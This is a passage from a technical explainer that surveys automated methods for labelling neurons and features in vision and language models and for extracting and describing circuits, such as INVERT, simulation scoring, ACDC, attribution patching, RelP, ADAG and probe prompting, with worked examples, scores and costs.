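This ratio, intersection over union, is 1 if the regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. The unit gets the label of the concept with the highest ratio, if that ratio is above 0.04.

The meaning of a score of 0.04 depends on the size of the concept. If sky covers 10% of all pixels and a unit marks 0.5% of them, all in the sky, the unit scores only 0.05, although it never responds strongly to anything else. But if a concept covers just 0.5% of the pixels, a unit that also marks 0.5% scores 0.04 with about 92% of its marked region outside the concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even with a cut-off of 0.04, only a small fraction of units get a label in the network that Bau and colleagues found most interpretable.

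Bau and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether the labels described the image regions that most activated each unit of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Among the units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer, the crowdworkers accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has few words for simple patterns. For example, the program labelled one unit "crosswalk" that a person had labelled "horizontal lines". Broden also omits distinctions such as "left" and "top", so the program would probably have given the left-facing and right-facing dog-head detectors the same label and hidden the motif.

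Bau and colleagues also replaced the units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random combinations of those units, which keeps all the information in the layer. This cut the number of distinct concepts the program could match by 80%. In AlexNet, unlike in BERT, single units were much better candidates for labels than random directions.

Marking regions in images is expensive. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, introduced a method called INVERT that needs only a list of what each image contains. It takes one image with the concept and one without, both at random, and asks how often the first activates the unit more:

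AUC = P(f(image with concept) > f(image without))

A perfect detector scores 1, and a unit unrelated to the concept scores about 0.5. INVERT can join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and includes a significance test. Bykov and colleagues checked the labels on output units, whose correct labels are known. In three image classifiers, INVERT found the right class for 73% to 87% of the units, compared with 19% to 20% for Network Dissection. In two networks trained to outline objects, both methods were right at least 95% of the time.

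A high AUC can still be misleading when a concept is rare. INVERT labels one unit "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck", with an AUC of 0.96. Only 150 of the 50,000 images show one of these vehicles. On average, an image of one activates the unit less strongly than about 2,000 images of other things do. A broader label covering most motor vehicles except cars has an AUC of only 0.82.

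Neither method can name a concept that nobody has labelled. High-low frequency detectors surprised the people who found them, so a list drawn up in advance would probably have left them out.

### An explainer and a simulator

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, did away with the list. Their method uses one language model, the explainer, to read text excerpts that activate a neuron and describe what the neuron responds to. The explainer sees the activation on each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A second model, the simulator, reads only the description and some excerpts, and predicts the activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the actual activations a and the predictions s:

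r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

For a small example, take a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and a correct description of it. The activations here are made up:

| Token | They | don | 't | stop | here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Predicted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Both rows have a mean of 2. The top of the fraction is 4 + 4 + 0 + 48 + 4 = 60, the bottom is √(48 × 80) ≈ 62, and the score is about 0.97. Predicting 5 instead of 10 would give the same score, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

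The simulator would make the same predictions from the vaguer description "the word stop", so both descriptions score 0.97. If the test also includes the five tokens of "The bus stop is closed", on which the feature is inactive, the correct description still scores 0.97 over all ten tokens, but the vaguer one falls to 0.62. The test therefore distinguishes the descriptions only if it includes text like this, where "stop" appears but the feature is inactive. A typical test uses 20 strongly activating excerpts and five random ones, and five random excerpts will rarely contain the word "stop".

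Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of the 2019 language model GPT-2 XL. According to OpenAI's summary of the project, just over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, most scored poorly, and GPT-4 did worse than people. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even in the descriptions in which GPT-4 had most confidence, and little evidence that the neurons had a causal effect on the concepts named in their descriptions.

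### Labelling every neuron in a model

Results improved a lot within eighteen months. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They highlighted the activating tokens in each excerpt, because listing a number for every token had made the text hard to read. They also had the explainer write 25 descriptions per neuron and kept the one with the highest simulation score.

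The second change matters because attempts vary so much in quality. For one neuron, five attempts included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. To make repeated attempts practical, Choi and colleagues trained a small model to do the simulating. They also trained the explainer on descriptions that had scored well.

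Choi and colleagues compared the machine descriptions with those of a human expert, who spent six hours describing 100 neurons and could revise each description after seeing its score. The machine descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55 with a specially trained simulator, and 0.38 and 0.34 with one that had no special training. Because the scores depend heavily on the simulator, they are hard to compare with the average of 0.15 that Bills and colleagues had reported for another model. Choi and colleagues also warn that a trained simulator may learn to reward patterns in the wording that mean nothing to a person.

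The whole job cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. At the expert's pace it would have taken about 27,500 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work.

### What the scores measure

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator has to make a prediction for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that this is mostly wasted on the features of sparse autoencoders, which are zero almost everywhere, and that a description should separate inputs that activate the feature from inputs that don't. They propose several scores that need less compute, including detection and fuzzing. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, evaluate their own labels with FADE, a set of scores that adds clarity, purity and faithfulness.

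| Score | Test | A poor label that can do well |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation on each token | One that is too broad, if the test has few near misses |
| Detection | Pick out the texts that activate the feature | One with the right topic but the wrong token |
| Fuzzing | Pick out the texts in which the right tokens are marked | One with the right token but the wrong context |
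| Clarity | Write texts that fit the label and see if they activate the feature | One that covers only one of several meanings |
| Purity | See whether the feature also responds to things outside the label | One so broad that almost nothing is outside it |
| Faithfulness | Amplify the feature and see if the output moves towards the label | One that is wrong about which inputs activate the feature |

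A vague label can score well on detection but badly on clarity. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 texts activate a "stop" feature, six containing "don't stop" and four containing "won't stop", and that another 90 texts contain "stop" in other contexts. The label "the word stop" covers all ten activating texts, but 90% of the texts it covers don't activate the feature. The label "stop after don't" covers six of the activating texts and no others. On a test of the ten activating texts and ten random others, the vague label gets about 95% right and the narrow label 80%, because on average fewer than one of the random texts contains "stop". The narrow label scores higher on clarity, because a model that writes sentences from the vague label will produce some about bus stops and full stops, which don't activate the feature.

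EleutherAI, the research group behind this example and much of the work by Paulo and colleagues, found this weakness in practice when it asked a language model to write ten texts for each of 300 labels. For a significant fraction of the labels, the texts did not activate the feature, although some of these failures may be due to the model that wrote the texts rather than the labels.

A label's clarity and purity scores can also differ. For the InceptionV1 unit that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, the label "cat faces" would score well on clarity because cat faces activate the unit, but badly on purity because cars activate it too.

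To see which scores match human judgement, Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the accompanying texts. Fuzzing agreed best with the ratings (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those by the smaller Llama 3.1 70B, and both scored about as well as a person's. Descriptions based only on the strongest activations were specific but missed weaker ones, while those based on the whole range were sometimes too broad to be informative.

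Checking a label costs far more than writing it. Paulo and colleagues estimate that describing a million features costs $200. Scoring those descriptions by detection, with 100 texts per feature, would cost about $5,900, and the cheapest form of simulation would cost about $36,000. At these rates, labelling the 30 million features of the transcoder that Lindsey and colleagues used would cost roughly $6,000, and scoring the labels by detection would cost roughly $176,000, at 2024 prices.

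Human checks are more expensive still. Raters usually see only the images that activate a unit most, and say whether the label fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures only recall, so a label like "animal" would pass for a unit that responds only to lizards. They wanted to measure the correlation between the label and the activations over all images, which would cost about $600 per label if three people looked at every image. To reduce the cost, they mostly showed raters images on which the unit was active and a vision model expected the concept, then reweighted the answers to correct for this selection. They also allowed for the raters' errors, which affected about 13% of answers. Together, these changes cut the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720.

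### Describing what a feature does to the output

The inputs that activate a feature may not reveal what it does. EleutherAI found a feature that was active on unrelated function words and punctuation marks. The explainer could not identify a pattern in these inputs, and it could give a useful description only when it received the tokens that the feature promotes, such as "her", "she" and "herself".

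*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on sentences about business and competition and promotes words related to war. Its inputs and outputs together suggest that it represents war in a business or social setting, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

They propose two ways to describe the output side. The first, VocabProj, takes the direction v that the feature adds to the model's internal state and applies the model's own final step, which turns that state into a score for every possible next token:

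w = W · LayerNorm(v)

Here W is the matrix for that final step, and LayerNorm rescales the vector. The tokens with the highest entries in w are the ones the feature promotes most. The second method, TokenChange, amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 short random texts, then records which tokens' scores change most. A language model turns the list of tokens from either method into a description. Neither method has to search a large dataset for examples, so both take little compute.

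Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested feature descriptions in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In the output test, they generated text while amplifying the feature, then did the same for each of two random features. A judge model had to pick the set of texts that matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

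Descriptions based on inputs and those based on outputs each did better on the matching test, by up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining them usually gave the best results on both. But the input test is lenient, since a random description of an ordinary neuron should pass about half the time. On the output test, even with the better descriptions, the judge was right only 45% to 50% of the time for features from MLP layers, compared with about 66% for features of the model's running internal state, to which every layer adds its output.

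The two kinds of description often differ even when both pass. Among 100 features whose descriptions passed both tests, the descriptions were similar for 41. For 23 they described different aspects that made sense together, for another 23 the output description was more general, and for 13 there was no clear relation. Paulo and colleagues found that features that were hard to describe from their inputs tended to be slightly easier to describe from their effects.

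Output descriptions can also help find inputs that activate features that seem "dead" because nothing in the dataset activates them. Using only the tokens and descriptions from the output side, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts that activated 62% of the sampled dead features in the running state and 9% of those in MLP layers.

### Several labels for one unit

Most pipelines write one description per unit, even when the unit is polysemantic. The explainer then has to find something that unrelated texts have in common, and according to *NeuronScope* (2026) the result is a vague generalisation. Golimblevskaia and colleagues give "variety of words on variety of topics" as a typical example.

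*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) collects 1,000 texts from the top 1% of each feature's activations, uses a second model to group them by meaning into five clusters, and has a language model label each cluster. If the five labels are very different, the feature is probably polysemantic. One GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had marked as possibly monosemantic got labels for quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

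The developers then generated texts from each label and measured how well the neuron's activation separated them from ordinary texts, using the same AUC as INVERT. In GPT-2 XL, the best of a neuron's five labels averaged 0.85, and all five averaged 0.65. With labels taken at random from other neurons, the figures were 0.65 and 0.52. The 0.85 should therefore be compared with 0.65, the score for the best of five random labels, rather than with 0.5. The average label is only moderately better than a random one. PRISM also always makes five clusters, so it may split one meaning or merge two, and it uses only the top 1% of activations.

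### Agents that design their own tests

The methods so far mostly describe preselected examples. A human researcher would also create new inputs to test a guess, as the OpenAI team did when it drew curves. MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, does this for vision models. It is a language model that can view images and write code to run experiments.

*AnyBottle* (2026) includes a recent version of the agent's instructions. The agent can look up the images that most activate a unit, generate new images from a text prompt, edit existing ones, and measure the unit's response to any of them. It runs one to three prompts or edits at a time, revises its hypotheses, and must give a final label after 25 rounds. If all the top images show dogs, it could edit out the snout and see whether the activation falls. Such edits can help separate causes from correlations, which dataset examples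 alone can't do. But an edit may change more than the agent intended, and the agent can only test the hypotheses it thinks of.

Later agents have more freedom. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA's tools and lets the agent's code reuse results from earlier experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 that studies language models. In each round, it proposes three to five hypotheses and then chooses experiments to test them, including interventions on the model being studied.

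Running more experiments doesn't guarantee better labels. Oikarinen and colleagues found that MAIA's labels for two vision models were worse than those from a much simpler method, introduced in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024). That method describes a unit with a weighted list of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". The list can cover weak responses and several meanings, which helps when labels are scored by their correlation with the unit's responses over all images. The same laboratory developed the winning method and the evaluation, so an independent comparison would be useful. MAIA also used older language models than the ones available now.

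### What a label leaves out

A label of this kind usually describes the inputs on which a feature is active, and may not identify which part of the input matters. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the activations of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct back to earlier tokens. The eight preceding tokens accounted for most of the activation only in the first three layers. In later layers, a neuron may therefore be active on a highlighted word because of something much earlier in the text. Given information about these causes and the neurons' effects, a language model described eight groups of neurons about as well as a person did on the input side (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78) and better on the output side (0.81 against 0.65).

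Even a perfect description of the inputs that activate a feature doesn't explain how the network computes the feature or what later layers do with it. The car unit from the made-up example could get the label "cars" whether its weights compute AND or OR. OpenAI gives an example about later layers, in which a neuron that is active on full stops might make the next word start with a capital letter or might add one to a count of sentences. The neuron would get the same label and simulation score in either case, so one would have to follow its outgoing connections to find out which it does.

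## Extracting and describing whole circuits by machine

A list of labelled features doesn't show which of them a model uses for a given task or how they work together. To find that out, a program has to extract the relevant circuit and then describe what its parts do. Programs could already do much of the extraction in 2023. Automatic descriptions of whole circuits followed in 2025 and 2026, and they still depend on several human choices.

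### Removing connections one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers had been finding circuits by hand. They chose a behaviour, a set of prompts that produce it, and a number that measures it. They decided how finely to divide the model, for example into whole MLPs or single neurons. Then they disabled connections until only those the behaviour needs were left. This last step was slow, so Conmy and colleagues automated it with an algorithm called ACDC.

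One test of ACDC uses GPT-2 Small, which completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The nodes of the graph are MLPs and attention heads, which move information between words, and about 32,000 edges connect them. ACDC replaces the signal on an edge with the signal from a corrupted prompt, in which the first year ends in 01 and almost any ending would make sense. Researchers call this activation patching. It removes the edge's information about the 17 but keeps the signal normal, whereas setting the edge to zero could put the model in a state that it never reaches in normal use.

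ACDC starts with the full graph G and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it compares the current subgraph H with H′, the same subgraph without that edge. It removes the edge for good if

D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of output probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The threshold τ is the extra error the researcher will accept for removing one edge.

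In the example about years, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of them in the circuit that other researchers had found by hand. Results on other tasks were less consistent. Some attention heads lower the score of the right answer, and ACDC found these only with a very small threshold. In two tiny networks built to run a known algorithm, ACDC did badly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones but recovered the whole circuit when it replaced them with zeros. When nobody knows the circuit in advance, it is hard to tell which of these settings to trust.

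### Estimating the effect of every connection at once

ACDC has to run the model again for each edge it tests, which could mean 32,000 runs for the example about years. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these experiments with an estimate:

change in L ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

L measures the behaviour, e is the activation that the edge carries, and the derivative is the rate at which L changes with e. This method, called edge attribution patching, runs the model once on the clean prompt and once on the corrupted one. A single backward pass then gives the derivatives for all the edges, and the program keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects.

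The estimate assumes that L keeps changing at the same rate. This assumption fails for the made-up car unit, whose output is max(0, 2 × windows + 2 × wheels − 3). On an image with both windows and wheels, the output is 1 and the derivative with respect to windows is 2. The estimated effect of removing the windows is therefore (0 − 1) × 2 = −2, but the output only falls from 1 to 0. On an image with wheels alone, the unit is off and the derivative is 0, so the method would give windows no importance, even though adding them would switch the unit on.

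The errors can also be large in real models. On a task of completing a short program's documentation, the estimates correlated weakly with the true effects (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large as them. Even so, the method recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. A rough estimate may be good enough to separate the edges that matter from the thousands that do almost nothing. Syed and colleagues suggest using the estimates to remove edges first, then running ACDC on those that remain. They also warn that hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard, because people make mistakes when finding them.

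Later work made the estimates more accurate with integrated gradients, which average the derivative over several points between the corrupted and clean activations. In the car example, the derivative is 0 when the window activation is below 0.5 and 2 when it is above. The average is 1, so the estimate becomes −1, which is correct. However, each point needs another backward pass. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) includes this refinement in its survey of extraction methods.

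### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

An MLP contains thousands of neurons, so a graph whose nodes are whole MLPs shows little about individual features. For finer circuits, researchers mostly used sparse autoencoders or transcoders, because they expected circuits of ordinary neurons to be far too large. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the size of these circuits depends on what counts as a neuron and how its effect is estimated.

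An MLP first calculates one activation per neuron and then mixes all of them into its output. Earlier comparisons treated the entries of the mixed output as the neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the activations from before the mixing, circuits for the same task became about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because each of these activations passes through its own nonlinearity, which makes the model more likely to align features with single neurons.

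RelP, a better way to estimate each neuron's effect, closed most of the remaining gap. It treats each nonlinearity as multiplication by a fixed number, the one the nonlinearity applied on that input. This turns the model into a chain of additions and multiplications for that input, so the effects of the parts add up to the output. RelP needs one backward pass, while the researchers used ten for integrated gradients.

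They tested the circuits on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". Let m be the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit C, the researchers replaced the activations of all other neurons with their averages and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

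where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every neuron replaced. If m is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything replaced and 4.6 for the circuit, faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9. The researchers also replaced only the neurons in the circuit, which should remove the behaviour. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, much like circuits made of sparse autoencoder features.

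This removes the need to train an autoencoder and avoids its reconstruction errors. But a short list of neurons can still form a complicated circuit. When the researchers also pruned edges, starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

They then traced how the chat-trained version of Llama answers the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The program found 257 neurons, which already had machine-written labels from Choi and colleagues. The researchers picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful labels and sorted them by hand into six groups, such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had used learned features to find the same categories in a different model. This agreement is encouraging, but it would be stronger if the researchers had not known the categories beforehand and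 had not left out 234 neurons.

Changing the activations of a whole group usually had the expected effect. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Only changes to the "state" group left the top answer the same. Changing one neuron in the "say a capital" group was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state for most of the dataset's 50 questions.

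### Tracing concepts through an image classifier

An image given to a vision model usually contains several concepts, which a single circuit for the predicted class would mix. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) therefore extract many small circuits from one image. Their program starts from each unit whose activation on the image is in the top 1% of its activations across the dataset, then works forwards through the layers.

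To decide whether unit u connects to a unit v in the next layer, the program first sets u to zero and measures how far v falls. It ignores any rise in v and divides each fall by the total over all units in that layer. It then compares the images that activate the two units most:

overlap = |top images of u ∩ top images of v| / |top images of u|

The program keeps a connection if v depends unusually strongly on u and the overlap is above the layer's average. It then repeats this from v until it finds no more connections. The overlap condition is meant to exclude units that affect each other but seem to represent unrelated things.

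For a photograph of a scoreboard, the program found 17 circuits, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock. To check that such circuits matter, Kwon and colleagues switched off the circuits' units in the classifier ResNet-50. The score for the predicted class fell from 17.2 to 6.4 on average, but only to 15.7 when they switched off the same number of random units. In one case, the network had mistaken a small black dog for a football, and switching off a circuit related to footballs raised the score for the correct breed.

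Both criteria make the circuits easier to read, but they could hide a motif. Because the program ignores rises in v, it leaves out inhibition, including the mutual inhibition between the left-facing and right-facing dog-head pathways. The overlap criterion also favours connections between units that respond to the same images. A window detector whose top images show houses can still help to detect cars, but the program might drop its connection to the car detector. An earlier method by Rajaram and colleagues, which multiplies activations by gradients, builds one circuit from several example images. It did slightly better at ranking the edges that affect the network's output, but it doesn't separate the concepts.

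Kwon and colleagues displayed each unit as a set of image crops and wrote the text descriptions themselves. Circuits extracted from language models have the same limitation, because the output is a graph without labels. A program may find that neuron 8079 in layer 23 matters for naming capitals, but this doesn't reveal what the neuron represents. According to *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), the lack of such interpretations was the major downside of automated extraction. The graph can also change with the extraction settings.

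### Grouping neurons by their causes and effects

ADAG is a program that takes a set of prompts and produces a labelled circuit. It uses RelP to extract neurons, groups them into supernodes, and has language models describe each supernode. The grouping step is the main novelty, because Ameisen and colleagues had found no automatic method that met all their needs.

For each neuron f on each prompt, ADAG calculates two lists of numbers:

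input attribution to token i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ
output contribution to candidate j = f · ∂yⱼ/∂f

Here xᵢ is the model's representation of token i, and yⱼ is its score for a possible next token j. The input list shows which words in the prompt made the neuron active, even if they came much earlier. The output list shows which of the model's five most likely next tokens the neuron makes more or less likely.

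Two neurons belong together if both of their lists are similar. ADAG measures this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. It sets negative values to 0 and combines the input similarity a and the output similarity c through their harmonic mean:

s = 2ac / (a + c)

Suppose two neurons react to the same words (a = 0.9) but have different effects (c = 0.1). The harmonic mean is only 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. If their effects are opposite, s is 0. This matters because neurons that react to the same words often push the answer in opposite directions, and their effects would cancel out in one group. ADAG averages s over all the prompts on which it extracted both neurons.

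The result is a table S with a similarity for every pair of neurons. Spectral clustering treats this table as a network in which similar neurons have strong links. If D is a diagonal matrix containing each neuron's total similarity to the others, ADAG calculates

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

and takes the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. These give each neuron k coordinates, which place strongly linked neurons close together, and a standard algorithm then divides the neurons into k groups. A person chooses k.

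With 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons within a group had completely opposite effects. Simpler clustering methods applied directly to the lists left 10% to 23% of pairs with completely opposite effects. But the 64 groups were not cleanly separated, with a silhouette score of only 0.19, where 1 means perfectly distinct groups and about 0 means overlapping ones. The groups are probably better seen as a useful simplification than as natural parts of the model.

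### Describing and testing the groups

To describe a group's inputs, ADAG averages the input lists of its neurons and highlights the words with the highest values. A small model trained by Choi and colleagues then writes descriptions. To describe the outputs, ADAG gives Claude Haiku 4.5 the possible next tokens with scores from −10 to 10. In both cases, a simulator predicts the values from each description, and ADAG keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the actual values. Another model condenses the two descriptions into a short label.

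Arora and colleagues compared this step with an expert who described the eight groups in an existing hand-made circuit for the Dallas question. These are some of the correlations:

| Group | Inputs, machine | Inputs, human | Outputs, machine | Outputs, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.941 | 0.784 | 0.946 | 0.610 |
| Texas | 0.871 | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.951 |
| State | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.810 | 0.477 |
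| Say Austin | 0.437 | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.648 |

ADAG had an advantage because it could write 20 descriptions per group and keep the highest-scoring one. The comparison also used groups that people had made, so it doesn't show that descriptions of groups made automatically are equally good.

The researchers therefore ran the whole pipeline on the questions about capitals and switched off the resulting groups one at a time. On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. These three groups had informative effects:

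| Group switched off | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| "Capital city first token" | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| "Not southern capitals" | Austin 98.4%, Texas 1.2% |

Without the group for capital cities, the model names the state instead of its capital. Without the "Dallas Texas" group, its output becomes less certain about the state. The third group makes southern capitals less likely, so Austin becomes slightly more likely when that group is off. On a question whose answer is Atlanta, the model tended to answer "Georgia", and switching off a group labelled "state name bias" made Atlanta the more likely answer. These results support the labels, although switching off most of the other groups had very little effect.

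The short labels read better than some of the descriptions behind them. For a group about Iowa, the description of the inputs links "Rapids" to NYC, though the city is presumably Cedar Rapids. The same numbered group is also labelled "western state capitals" in one list and "Montana capitals" in another, which would matter to anyone searching the labels for a recurring pattern.

ADAG can also describe inputs and outputs correctly without identifying the computation between them. In the car example, an image with both windows and wheels gives each an input attribution of 1 × 2 = 2, whether the unit computes AND or OR. AND and OR would differ only on images with just windows or just wheels, so a researcher who wants to tell them apart has to include such cases among the prompts.

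The extraction is fast enough for large sets of prompts. On 10,000 addition problems, it took about six hours on four GPUs, or roughly nine GPU-seconds each. Arora and colleagues also used ADAG to find groups of neurons that affect whether a model gives harmful medical advice.

### Letting a language model do the grouping

Patel and colleagues tried a simpler approach, in which a language model, GPT-5 mini, describes the features in a graph and then sorts them into groups. It bases each description on five text examples and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then forms groups from the 50 most influential features and assigns the rest in batches of 50, leaving out any that seem irrelevant. In a final pass, it merges equivalent groups, corrects names and removes groups unrelated to the prompt.

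This costs about 5 cents for a graph pruned to between 40 and 80 features, and about 60 cents for one with around 585. The pipeline ignores each feature's layer and word, as well as the connections between features, so it can group two features because their descriptions are similar, even if they play different roles in the circuit.

The researchers used 15 graphs that people had already annotated to test whether a judge model could pick out the one feature in ten that belonged to a group. With groups of similar size, the judge succeeded 81% to 83% of the time for the machine's groups and 67% for the human ones. This test probably favours the machine, because the judge uses the same descriptions that GPT-5 mini used to form the groups. When the judge had to pick out text excerpts instead, it succeeded about 82% of the time for both kinds of group.

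A more demanding test used 100 questions about capitals. The unstated middle step was a US state in half the questions and a country in the other half. The pipeline found a group for the right state or country in 97 cases. In two others, the graph contained a suitable feature but the pipeline didn't group it, and in the last, the graph contained no such feature. Suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

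This is a good result, but the task suits the method well because Texas and Vermont have obvious names, and text examples for a Texas feature usually mention Texas. The instructions to GPT-5 mini also seem written for such questions. For example, they include advice to prefer "say California" to "say a place" and to keep groups for neighbouring states.

The labels were much less useful for arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues had found that a language model adds numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the answer. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition problems and had a model classify the 1,885 resulting labels. Only 12 described an arithmetic mechanism. About two thirds referred to tokens in the input, such as a digit or the plus sign, and most of the others described the group only as promoting numbers.

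The usual scores did not reveal this failure. On the arithmetic graphs, the judge still identified the right feature 87% of the time, because a group of features about digits is easy to recognise. A high score therefore shows that the members of a group have something in common, but not that the label explains what the group does. These labels leave out the two parallel paths, which would be the interesting part for someone looking for circuit motifs.

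The pipeline also had more difficulty with ordinary neurons than with transcoder features. On the questions about capitals, it grouped 60% of the features but only 22% of the neurons. For a question about Burlington, it found a Vermont group among the features but not among the neurons. Arora and colleagues showed that a few hundred neurons can reproduce a behaviour, but many of those neurons may have no simple description. Training a transcoder can therefore still save work when labelling the circuit.

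### Checking features on new prompts

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) labels features by testing how they respond to variations of the original prompt. A language model writes four or five of these variations, called probes, which keep a similar structure but change the content. The program records where each feature is most active and uses fixed rules to assign it a role.

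In the Dallas prompt, for instance, one feature is most active on the word "is", and on the probes it is also active on "the" and "as". The word "capital" comes soon after each of these positions, so the program labels the feature "Say (capital)" rather than treating it as a detector of "is". Other features respond to the same content word each time, to several related words, or weakly to the whole prompt. The program gives these different roles, and features with the same role and name form a supernode.

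Because the rules are explicit, a researcher can see why any feature got its label. For example, a feature counts as a detector for one word if it peaks on that word in at least 80% of the probes and never peaks on another word when active. Birardi and Paulo adjusted these thresholds on pilot circuits and did not measure how much the results depend on them. The lists of function words are in English, and the method did not transfer cleanly to French.

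For the Dallas prompt, the program placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight groups, while a human annotation of the same prompt has 21 features in five groups. The program's groups carried 53% of the influence from the input to the output, compared with 30% for the human groups. They are more complete, but it would be much harder for a person to check every feature in them.

To test the labels, Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about other states by suppressing the features for the state in question and amplifying those for Texas. The model switched to Austin for 40 of the other 49 states with the machine's groups, compared with 38 with the human annotation of the Texas features. Random features never caused the switch, and features chosen only for their influence caused it for at most 6 states.

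The swap succeeded for 73% of pairs of states and 78% of pairs in questions about book authors, but only 42% for company founders and 19% for painters. Each figure counts the best result from seven combinations of groups, tried at various strengths. Random features succeeded in less than 8% of cases in every domain, but the researchers tried only three random sets for each pair, which left fewer chances for a success.

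Simply suppressing an answer is weak evidence, because disrupting a model is much easier than changing its answer to a particular alternative. In three of the four domains, the random features reduced support for the original answer more than the labelled features did, but they rarely led to the intended new one.

### The choices that people still make

All three ways of describing circuits replace much of the reading and sorting that researchers used to do by hand. The resources they require are difficult to compare because the methods cover different steps and the teams used different hardware.

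| Method | Basis for grouping | Reported machine cost | Settings that people choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | Similar causes and effects | About 9 GPU-seconds per addition problem for extraction | Attribution threshold, number of groups |
| Patel and colleagues | Similar written descriptions | 3 to 61 cents per graph | Pruning threshold, written instructions |
| Birardi and Paulo | Similar responses to new prompts | 14 to 24 minutes per prompt on one GPU | Influence threshold, rules for roles |

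People choose the task first, and that choice affects every later step. A circuit for the Dallas question explains why the model ranks Austin above the alternatives, and a different measure or set of prompts would pick out other neurons. Good prompts are also easier to choose when researchers already have an idea of the answer. Questions about state capitals are popular partly because researchers know the model should identify the state as an intermediate step.

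The threshold determines how much of the model the graph includes. ADAG drops neurons whose estimated effect is below 0.5% of the total score of the top answers, even though many small effects can add up. In their work on neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons from the graphs by hand. A lower threshold leaves more to describe, and Patel and colleagues paid about twelve times as much for their denser graphs as for their sparser ones.

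The number of groups determines how detailed the labels can be. Arora and colleagues used 64 groups for the capitals and 20 for the medical prompts. Too few groups would merge Texas with its neighbours, while too many would split one role across several groups. Patel and colleagues let the language model set the number of groups, but they instruct it on which distinctions to keep and which features to ignore. Features for sentence structure usually count as irrelevant, for example, which could be a serious problem in a circuit for subject-verb agreement.

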